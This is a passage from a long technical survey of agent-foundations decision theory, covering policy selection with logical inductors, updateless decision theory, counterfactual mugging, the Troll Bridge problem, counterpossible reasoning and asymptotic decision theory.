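Whether the method works depends on f. If the predictor's forecast is simple enough for the agent to compute by day f(n), the agent already knows it when choosing a policy, and the original problem returns. A slower-growing f lets the method work with weaker predictors, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies, because very early prices may be unreliable. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f.

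A reader suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. Beliefs early enough to leave out every fact the agent should ignore also leave out facts it needs. Choosing the right moment would require already knowing which facts to ignore and which to keep. Soto's argument is a convincing objection to a fully general rule for f, though it doesn't rule out that some choices may work well in the situations agents actually meet.

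The agent may also have some harmful information from the start. abramdemski describes a creator who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If its axioms include facts about itself that let it infer that it exists, then even at an early stage it may have no reason to plant anything. The method also fails when exploration itself leads to a penalty, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

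Proof-based agents gain less from stopping early. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. An agent that ran only a very short search in PA could prove that if it took one box, the predictor would find a proof of this and fill the box, so it would take one box. But an agent that may think for longer would have to recognise a moment to stop when it could prove both that the predictor could still predict it and that the predictor's proofs were reliable. The commenter thinks such a moment is very unlikely to exist, because of the bounded form of Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can come to trust a stronger system without a proof of its soundness, so it is quite likely to have a suitable period in which to stop.

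### A bit that the predictor does not know

A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration removes the difficulty in Garrabrant's first example, but Garrabrant gives a second example in which the agent still does badly. On day n the agent learns a random bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor uses its own logical inductor, Q, which is far more powerful than the agent's but learns the bits much later. It also knows exactly what the agent would do for each value of the bit. The payoff is

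$$U_n = \frac{A_n + b_n\cdot 100\cdot Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000}.$$

So when the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor believes that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The agent has four policies, with these payoffs in thousandths:

| Act if the bit is 0 | Act if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
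| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The last policy is the best, but the agent adopts the first. When it sees a 1, its action cannot change what it would have done on seeing a 0, so it takes the 10. When it sees a 0, it cannot get the bonus, so it takes the 10 again. If the agent did not know the bit, it would learn through exploration that the 5 is worth 55 on average and the 10 only 10, because the predictor would foresee each exploratory 5.

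Demski and Garrabrant give a card game with the same structure and a more ordinary predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff makes it best for him to be honest, and he reasons well about Alice. If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does so, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time, so before the draw she would want to commit to hiding even a low card.

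Garrabrant sees this pattern in poker and in plausible deniability. People who have no secret may still do well to act as guardedly as they would if they had one. The example also matters for an agent that can change its own program. Before it learns bₙ, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5 if it sees a 0, so by its own standards it should replace its decision rule.

Updateless choice deals with the example by choosing a policy from the agent's beliefs before it saw the bit. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the version that chooses a whole policy as

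$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big),$$

where u is the utility, π* is the agent's own policy and p is its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations. The bit enters only as an input to the policy. With a prior of one half for each value, the agent compares the averages in the table and chooses the last row. It takes the 5 on seeing a 0, although it then knows that this costs it 5.

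Nesov proposed a well-known test case, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay. UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying is worth ½ × \$100 − ½ × \$10 = \$45.

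### Why a logical inductor has no suitable prior

Suppose Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin. UDT then needs the probabilities the agent had before it computed the digit. A logically omniscient prior can't supply them, because it assigns probability 1 to the true parity from the start. A logical inductor's prices express uncertainty about the digit, but they don't provide what UDT needs.

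A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior that covers every possibility and reaches its current beliefs by conditioning on what it observes. It can therefore set an observation aside and return to the prior. A logical inductor changes its prices by continuing to compute, and its later prices are not its first prices conditioned on an observation. Demski and colleagues add that its early prices can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent. A policy that looked best according to those early prices would therefore be practically arbitrary.

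Size is also a problem, because a logical inductor learns a whole new set of prices by thinking, and a policy must include an action for each possible set. To choose a policy, the agent needs early probabilities for sentences that describe its later prices. But at any finite time it has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced.

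*Universal Inductors* describes one attempt to supply a prior. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of zeros and ones, where each position can stand for the truth value of a sentence. Its probabilities are fully coherent at every stage in this setting. Conditioning them on the theorems of PA gives a logical inductor for PA, and conditioning them on the theorems of ZFC gives one for ZFC. It therefore seems that an agent could undo the conditioning and use the original probabilities to choose a policy.

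*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. UDT needs uncertainty about the results of computations, whereas a universal inductor without information about which theory it is in has uncertainty about theories. A short program generates all the digits of π, so a powerful universal inductor assigns high probability to a string that begins like π continuing like π, even without the axioms of PA. A string that follows π for a long time and then departs from it is much more complicated, so it gets a much lower probability. The agent therefore cannot give reasonable weight to the case in which the digit came out differently, which is the case that matters in counterfactual mugging.

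Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction*, which Demski and colleagues outline, addresses the problem of size more directly by imposing extra conditions on the probabilities of sentences too large for the inductor to have priced yet. These conditions make each change in the prices a Bayesian update, which gives the agent something it can treat as an observation, but they don't make its early beliefs better informed.

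Demski and colleagues change the coin in counterfactual mugging to describe how an agent with a poor prior ought to behave. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. A UDT agent then uses those tosses to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, and bases the chance of a reward on the total probability that the agent pays. The agent then ignores the practice tosses and pays, as it would with a fair coin.

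So a Bayesian UDT agent uses evidence in the ordinary way unless its choice affects what happens in cases where the evidence would have been different. An agent that treated the results of its computations as evidence in this way could start with bad beliefs and still benefit from thinking. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to make a logical inductor behave this way. In 2023, Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT by adding conditions to logical induction, but Demski and colleagues consider it "not a very good one". *UDT1.01*, a series of forum posts, develops another algorithm for agents with limited computing power.

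## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent take some acts for reasons other than their estimated value. In the Troll Bridge problem, acting for such reasons can lead to the worst outcome. An agent can cross a bridge or stay on its own side. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying has a utility of 0. But if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a fault in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, for a utility of −10. Sam Eisenstat worked out the results, and the story probably comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Abram Demski presented both in the 2019 LessWrong post *Troll Bridge*.

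In the first version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return −10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses would get 10. The agent in the problem works like modal UDT. It searches for proofs from the best payoff to the worst, and at each payoff it checks crossing before staying.

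### The proof that the bridge would blow up

Let T be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses.
2. The text of U() shows that staying pays 0, so the agent never gets as far as looking for payoffs of −10. Since it crosses, PA must prove that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
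4. It follows that PA also proves, vacuously, that crossing pays 10. This is the first proof the agent looks for, so PA can verify that the agent finds it and crosses. PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves T, then crossing leads to −10, which is what T says. This establishes □T → T.
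7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, because steps 3 and 4 would then make PA inconsistent. The agent finds the proof that staying yields 0, and stays.

Step 6 is easy to misunderstand. PA can prove □T → T only because, once there is a proof of T, this agent could cross only if the logic were inconsistent. *pitfalls with proofs*, which retells the story with an agent called Rob, had a mistaken explanation of this step that had to be corrected.

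Demski does not object to the agent's choice in this version. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But the agent's reasoning looks wrong, because it is certain of an explosion when it ought to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains the same puzzle without the troll, and the reasoning looks wrong there too.

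### The comparison with the Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the problem with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. EDT advises an agent who would enjoy smoking not to smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Most people find this advice wrong, since refraining from smoking does not remove the lesion. The two cases match closely:

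| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault in the agent | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault makes more likely | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault causes | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| What the agent does | Refuses to smoke | Refuses to cross |

According to Demski, EDT and the proof-based agent both evaluate an act by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and working out what follows.

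Demski has defended EDT against cases like the Smoking Lesion, but accepts that those defences fail here. Eells's defence, for example, relies on self-knowledge. A smoker can notice a craving before deciding, so smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion. But an agent that reasons in PA cannot establish that PA is consistent by examining itself, so nothing it learns beforehand cancels the evidence that crossing provides.

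### An agent that should be able to weigh the risk

One would expect an agent with probabilities to cross if it thought its logic was very likely to be sound. The second version of the problem shows that it may still refuse. The agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and probability 0 to everything refutable, and it follows a chicken rule:

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0: cross
    if P(stay) = 0: stay
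    otherwise take the act with the higher expected utility,
        and stay if they are equal
```

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. With T defined as before, the argument is shorter:

1. Suppose that T is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of T. If P(cross) is above 0, its expected utility conditional on crossing is −10, which is less than the 0 for staying. It therefore cannot have crossed because crossing looked better.
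3. So it crossed because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. This proves □T → T, and by Löb's theorem T is provable.

The agent concludes that crossing is worth −10, so it doesn't cross. If its logic is consistent, it will never prove that it doesn't cross, so the danger it is avoiding never arises.

The proof does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from an explosion is 10 units, an agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought the bridge would probably hold. If the loss is only a millionth of a unit, such an agent would cross unless it was at least 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion. The agent in the problem refuses in both cases. It may be almost certain that its logic is sound, but given that it crosses, it is certain that the first line made it cross. Demski therefore regards its refusal as a plain mistake, unlike the proof-based agent's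 refusal.

Demski first assumed that the agent is logically omniscient, but argues that it only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A commenter under *Troll Bridge* objected that if □ means "provable in PA", step 2 fails, because a limited agent might cross before it has found the proof of T. If □ instead means "provable within the agent's search", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem can fill this gap, but only with further assumptions, since a limited search will not always find the right proof.

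### From the chicken rule to exploration

It seems that an agent could settle the matter by crossing now and then to see what happens. But exploring is not obviously a better reason to cross than the chicken rule. Demski connects the two through a series of small changes:

- Take any act that you prove you will not take.
- Take any act to which you give probability 0.
- Take any act to which you give a probability below ε.
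- Take each act at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are equivalent if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences it can refute. The last rule replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness.

A troll for an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. The agent faces the bridge repeatedly. On each round, it explores with a small probability, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the chicken rule and then takes the act with the higher expected utility. Suppose the agent has a proof of T on some round and crosses. It knew that crossing had the lower expected utility, so it was either exploring or following the chicken rule. In both cases the bridge blows up. This again gives □T → T, and so T.

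Demski claims that the same thing happens to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. It might cross safely for a long time, collect 10 on nearly every round and seem to have learned that crossing is safe. Eventually it would find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the derivation.

### A learner that does no logic

The troll can also cause problems for a reinforcement learner that does not look for proofs, because what the learner learns depends on whether it starts out crossing or staying. Suppose it explores on 1 per cent of rounds and crosses on half of those. If it crosses on all other rounds, few of its crossings are exploratory, so its average reward for crossing is about 9.9 and it keeps crossing. If it stays on all other rounds, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 every time, and keeps staying.

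In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could simply cross and be fine. The reinforcement learner's problem fails the first test. Its refusal becomes inevitable if the troll also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings. But then nobody can get a first success, so refusing is sensible and this modified problem fails the second test.

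*Musings on Exploration* goes further and calls the troll an unfair opponent for exploring agents in general. An agent learns what its actions cause by experimenting, and one can design a troll to punish almost any method of experimenting. The troll might blow up the bridge when an agent acts at random, when it crosses to gain information, or when a human feels like trying something unusual. The post first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if it were true. A commenter pointed out that this is random too, and the author agreed that a troll could punish it by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crossed without ranking crossing highest.

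This objection is fair for the versions that punish exploration, but it doesn't apply to the probabilistic version without exploration, where an agent with consistent logic could cross every time without being punished.

### Whether a logical inductor would stop crossing

Demski, posting as abramdemski, had already sketched the argument about logical inductors in 2017. A commenter doubted it and suggested looking at an inductor in which a single trader starts with 90 per cent of the money and trades to get the agent to cross.

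Diffractor took up this suggestion in *passing troll bridge*, a 2018 forum post. In this version, the payoff is 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying, and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge, which it does only when the agent is exploring. Diffractor found that whether the agent crosses depends on how quickly the inductor's prices respond to a proof. If a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as the deductive process proves it, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

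The standard inductor seems able to fail too, for a less obvious reason. Its budget limits do not restrict purchases of shares in a proved sentence, because those purchases carry no risk. A trader with almost no money can wait for a proof that crossing leads to an explosion and then buy an enormous number of shares in that sentence. These purchases overwhelm the rich trader, and the agent stops crossing on purpose. So if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent crosses only when exploring, and crossing does lead to an explosion. This is the implication Löb's theorem needs.

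The same purchases could defeat a rich trader in the five-and-ten problem once a proof appeared that taking the 10 pays well. Diffractor concludes that this invalidates an earlier argument that different logical inductors can settle on different acts in that problem. The order in which proofs appear might instead determine which act an inductor settles on.

Diffractor's remedy limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell in a day. A rich trader called the enforcer supports the price of crossing. It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents and is willing to spend all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying, which is worth 0.5. If a proof of the explosion appeared, small traders could no longer overwhelm the enforcer, and the agent would keep crossing for a good reason. The bridge would hold despite the proof,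 so the step from "provable" to "true" fails.

The enforcer loses money when the agent explores and the bridge blows up, but gains on the much more common ordinary crossings. Diffractor argues that an enforcer with a large enough starting budget is very unlikely ever to run out of money. The argument assumes that results of safe crossings arrive at least as quickly as results of explosions. It also relies on a result about gamblers with unequal bankrolls that Diffractor expects to be true but did not prove.

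With this limit, the process is strictly speaking no longer a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it by betting rapidly increasing amounts on sentences whose prices adjust too slowly after a proof. Every theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved about logical inductors still holds for it. Diffractor calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to need exploration steps.

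Demski objected in 2021 that such an agent succeeds only because its beliefs don't strictly follow logic. Its prices adjust slowly, which leaves free money for other traders, and an agent that corrected this would have more accurate beliefs but make a worse decision. No principle of good reasoning explains why it should leave the error alone in this one case. There may be a better reason to be less strict, since a comment under *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". But this doesn't help an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it proves.

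### Whether refusing is a mistake

The first comment under *Troll Bridge* defends the proof-based agent by putting its reasoning in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that it is consistent, so it would be inconsistent, and the bridge would blow up. It concludes that it is better not to cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess in which a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player rejects this winning move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. When the commenter persisted, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because the player expects to play badly after it.

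On this test the proof-based agent may be sane. It has an independent reason not to cross, because it never takes a risk it cannot prove safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it takes risks all the time. It thinks crossing is bad only because crossing would show that something was wrong with it, and it thinks that only because it expects to reject crossing as bad.

Another commenter distinguished between the agent's standpoint and an observer's. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic has failed, and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and sees this as the problem the example reveals. This diagnosis is also the most convincing, though it doesn't explain how to calculate what a logical fact causes.

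A reader named Stuart objected that the result depends on what the agent's code does by default when its other conditions fail. Demski answered that it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. The troll can also be adapted to the code. If the probabilistic agent breaks ties by crossing, the troll can blow up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie, and the proof still works. Such an agent no longer seems to think that it controls whether PA is consistent, but its argument against crossing is just as circular.

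A commenter has also suggested that the agent should think less. It could tell itself that it is generally reasonable, conclude that crossing is probably fine, and stop there. The commenter proposed giving an EDT agent an extra act, "stop thinking about this", or letting it return to the beliefs it held before it found the harmful proof.

Demski objects that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. Policy selection faces the same trade-off. Restoring earlier beliefs can also harm the agent. Suppose Omega rewards one act and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that Omega is doing this. An agent that realises it and then restores its earlier beliefs no longer knows which act to take, and Omega punishes it anyway.

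Demski also considers that the problem may be too hard and that agents may always be vulnerable to this kind of argument. Removing the chicken rule would stop the argument, but would also allow the much more common spurious proofs that the rule was meant to block. Demski does not expect Troll Bridge to come up often, and can imagine alien superintelligences trolling a human-made AI, but does not rank this high among possible dangers. Troll Bridge is meant to test theories of what would follow from an action the agent does not take. It is a reasonable test because even a program that always crosses passes the first version.

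### Giving proofs less influence over action

Demski's proposal in 2021 keeps the agent certain of whatever it proves but does not let proofs dictate its choice. The agent has a separate estimate of what would happen if it crossed, and acts on that estimate instead of on its expected utility conditional on crossing. Suppose that this separate estimate is 10 and stays at 10 even if the agent proves T. One can then go through the argument again:

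1. Suppose that T is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The expected utility conditional on crossing is −10, but the agent does not use it. It may have crossed because its separate estimate was 10, which is a good reason.
3. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, so □T → T does not follow, and Löb's theorem cannot supply a proof of T.

Without that proof, the conditional expected utility can also be 10. The two estimates agree in reality and differ only in the hypothetical case where T is provable. This matters to Demski, who argues on other grounds that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose two estimates differ.

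A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski thinks this would no longer be a genuine Troll Bridge problem, because the troll would punish everyone who chooses differently from EDT. EDT does not cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing would be correct.

It is harder to make the two estimates agree without forcing them to. One idea is a new kind of conditional bet. When traders build such bets out of ordinary shares and the deductive process proves T, the share in "the agent crosses and U = 10" becomes worthless, and the conditional price falls with it. Demski would instead make the conditional bet a single contract that traders cannot split. It would pay out only if the agent crossed and got 10, and would return the trader's stake if the agent stayed. A proof of T alone would not settle this contract, so traders could keep its price high as long as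 real crossings went well. The agent would probably still need a chicken rule, but it could also cross because the contract's price was high, so the troll's argument would fail. Demski admitted that this sounds like "a huge hack" and had not worked out the details.

One commenter doubted that separating the estimates is enough. Suppose the agent gets its separate estimates from some system X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X resembles PA closely enough, the original argument works inside X, and the agent again refuses to cross. To avoid this, X would have to lack some feature of ordinary logic, and the commenter asked why not use that weaker logic throughout.

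Demski called this a serious concern. Even an inductor that starts without any logic might come to rely on something like PA and so become vulnerable. The proposal therefore allows a rational agent to cross but does not guarantee it. The agent could still refuse if money is initially distributed among its traders in the wrong way.

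## Counterfactuals in place of conditional probabilities

Demski's remedy for Troll Bridge gives the agent a separate, counterfactual estimate of what would happen if it crossed, which can differ from what is likely given that it crosses. Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) uses a standard example of the difference. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. EDT uses the first kind of "if" to evaluate acts, and its critics want to use the second.

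Soares and Fallenstein show what the first kind can cost in a case they call Evidential Blackmail. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher demands \$100 million if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and the system will refuse, and explains all this in the demand. Once the demand arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal and the system loses \$100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and it loses \$150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Because it pays, it receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, and it loses \$100.2 million on average, compared with \$0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

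CDT refuses to pay because it holds the scandal fixed while it varies the act. In other cases, though, CDT holds too much fixed. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). CDT treats the copy's act as independent of the agent's, so it defects and gets 1. The agent and its copy must act alike, so cooperating would have given 2. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, credit Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea that the agent should vary the output of its program, not the behaviour of one machine that runs it.

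A deterministic program can return only what it does return, so asking what would happen if it returned something else means reasoning about something logically impossible. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible condition a counterpossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, notes that the orthodox account makes all counterpossibles true. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave just the same" are then both true. So are "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 10" and "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 0". The account therefore doesn't help in choosing between acts. Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are quick to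 check is also quick to solve. This claim would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP.

### A graph with a node for the program

Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt adapts the cause-and-effect diagrams that CDT uses. The new diagram also has nodes for programs, with arrows from each program to whatever its output determines. To evaluate an act, the agent makes the same cut as CDT, but at its own program's node. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, arrows run from A() to both players' acts, so the agent compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. In the five-and-ten problem, one arrow runs from A() to U(), and setting the A() node to 10 gives a payoff of 10. This is true even if the text of A() implies that it returns 5, because the agent has cut the link between the text and the node.

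This answer is right only because someone has already drawn the right diagram. A general method would have to find programs in a physical description of the world, and recognise the agent's program even when another machine runs it in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. MIRI describes two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Whether the first robot should choose as if it controlled both depends on what counts as "yourself".

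Finding exact copies of the agent would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the diagram includes this dependence, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. At 70 per cent, the two values swap. The agent's choice therefore depends on how strongly the opponent's action is tied to its own, and a search for exact copies would miss that connection.

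Even with a finished diagram, it is unclear which other logical facts should change with the output. If A() returned 10 instead of 5, a program that doubles its output would return 20 instead of 10. It is harder to say what would happen to a program that predicts A() from a rough model, or one that has usually agreed with A() without referring to it. If PA proves that A() returns 5, it is also unclear whether changing the node should change what PA proves or make PA wrong. This matters in Troll Bridge, where an agent that lets the consistency of PA vary with its action refuses to cross. Soares and Fallenstein do not know which laws of logic such a counterfactual breaks, or even whether the question is meaningful.

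A single node can also leave out relevant physical facts. For example, an agent may be at risk of overheating, and some acts may take more computation than others. A diagram that replaces the agent's transistors with one node may no longer contain the information needed to predict whether it will overheat.

### A proof search that misjudges other programs

The second attempt needs no diagram because U() already describes the whole world. Soares and Fallenstein replace counterfactuals with provable implications from A() = a. A proof about U() covers every copy of the agent, so the copies don't have to be located. The search goes from the best outcome to the worst, as in modal UDT, and is safe for an agent that runs this same search. But it works only if some act provably leads to a good outcome, and often none does when chance affects the result.

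Soares and Fallenstein show that the search fails for some other programs, although they meant it as a general definition of the best available act. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and apply the search to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. A search that checks Med before High therefore selects Med as the best act.

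The five-and-ten problem gives an even simpler failure. Suppose a program always returns 10, and a proof search evaluates its options, starting with the 5. PA proves that the program does not return 5, so it also proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 10". By the search's criterion, the program should have taken the 5.

### No counterfactual facts, or different source code

Taylor thinks no good theory of logical counterfactuals is possible, because reasoning about a contradictory world eventually reaches the contradiction. Taylor offers two alternatives.

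One option is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While deciding, the agent is uncertain which act it will take, and it can use ordinary if-then statements about each. In the five-and-ten problem, it knows from the text of U() that taking the 10 gives 10 and taking the 5 gives 5, so it takes the 10. But this works only while the agent remains uncertain. If it becomes sure that it will take the 5 before it decides, it is open to spurious proofs again. Nonrealism therefore still needs something like the chicken rule, and Taylor accepts that Troll Bridge is then a problem. Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice, because for an observer who has already run A(), every if-then statement about the act A() didn't take is true.

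Taylor prefers the other alternative, policy-dependent source code, which treats reading one's own code as an observation that a policy covers. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A and then does X. If its policy had been to do Y after reading A, its code could not have been A. It would have had some other code B, and would have read B instead. Every world the robot considers is then logically consistent.

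Suppose an agent choosing between the 5 and the 10 had a proof that its code returns 5. The proof would be about that code, and if the agent took the 10, its code would be different. The proof is therefore irrelevant to what the agent would get by taking the 10. The agent still values the 10 at 10 and takes it, so its code doesn't return 5, and a sound system could not have proved that it does. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

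The drawback is that the agent's choice now has implications for the past. If its code were different, the programmers would have written something different, and they must have had some reason to. In the discussion under Taylor's post, Demski objects that these other worlds may be too strange to guide a choice. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has always earned 10 by taking the 10. A world in which its code takes the 5 despite this experience could be very unlike the real one, and taking the 5 might earn 100 there.

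Demski sketches how this could stop the agent from learning. The sketch uses programs with a built-in exception. The Nth program takes the 5 if at least N rounds have passed and it has taken the 5 on no more than 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are very rich, then one of the first ten or so programs probably has a world that looks much better than the real one. The agent imitates that program, and so takes the 5 whenever its share of 5s falls to about a tenth. Demski admits that this argument is loose.

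Taylor replies that the alternative is even stranger. If a utility maximiser took the 5, it would be more reasonable to infer that it was not really a maximiser than that maximising had led it to take the 5. This is a fair point about plausibility, but it does not show that an agent will choose well by considering the more plausible world. One could limit the changes by keeping the code the same except for a special case that returns the other act. Taylor calls this kind of fix "stupid", since a troll could punish it, and considers the whole theory unfinished.

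### Learning what other acts would do

Perhaps an agent could learn its counterfactuals instead of deriving them. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a series of agents, each of which computes what the earlier ones did and how well various traders predicted the results. The traders resemble those of a logical inductor, but each receives a possible act a as an input and trades as if the agent were going to take it. Their trades produce separate probabilities Pₙ[a] for each act. On day n the agent calculates

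$$E_n[a](U_n) = \sum_{\sigma} P_n[a](\sigma)\, U_n(\sigma),$$

where σ runs over strings of n bits that describe possible worlds, and it takes the act with the highest value. The method then judges each trader by what it predicted for the act that the agent actually took.

This method does not divide by the probability of an act, but nothing corrects the predictions for acts that the agent never takes, so a rich trader can still keep the agent from taking the 10. Garrabrant calls this the unobservability of untaken actions, and Benson-Tilsen expects the method to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

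Asymptotic decision theory tries to get round the obstacle through optimism. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the agent has a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a function that takes a way of choosing and returns a payoff, so it represents a guess about how the world depends on the agent. Each day the agent does the following:

1. It uses a logical inductor to estimate what each embedder would pay the agent itself. It rejects any embedder whose estimate is too far from the payoff it really expects.
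2. It estimates the best payoff that it could get under each remaining embedder.
3. It picks the embedder that promises most, and acts as would be best if that embedder were correct.

Suppose taking the 10 is worth 1, taking the 5 is worth 0.5, and the agent has been taking the 5. A false embedder under which the 10 is worth nothing fits this experience as well as the true one. The agent can get at most 0.5 under the false embedder and 1 under the true one, so it follows the true one and takes the 10 without forced exploration. The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, because the true embedder puts the same policy into both the agent and the predictor, so a policy of taking one box earns the million.

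Optimism becomes dangerous when the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every n there is an embedder under which it gives n shocks and then a reward on every later press. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

Treating the world as a function of the agent's act also creates a weakness. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may take one of two boxes, and Omega puts \$1,000 in whichever box it predicts that this particular kind of agent will not take. One box is shiny and worth \$10 in itself. The agent can compute what the other box would have paid, and it is always more. As a result, the agent switches unpredictably, taking each box about half the time. It earns about \$5 a round, while a program that always took the same box would average about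 \$500, since Omega is not predicting that program. One might call this problem unfair, but proving that the method performs well requires a definition of fairness. The post proposes one, but leaves open whether the method does as well as it should under that definition.

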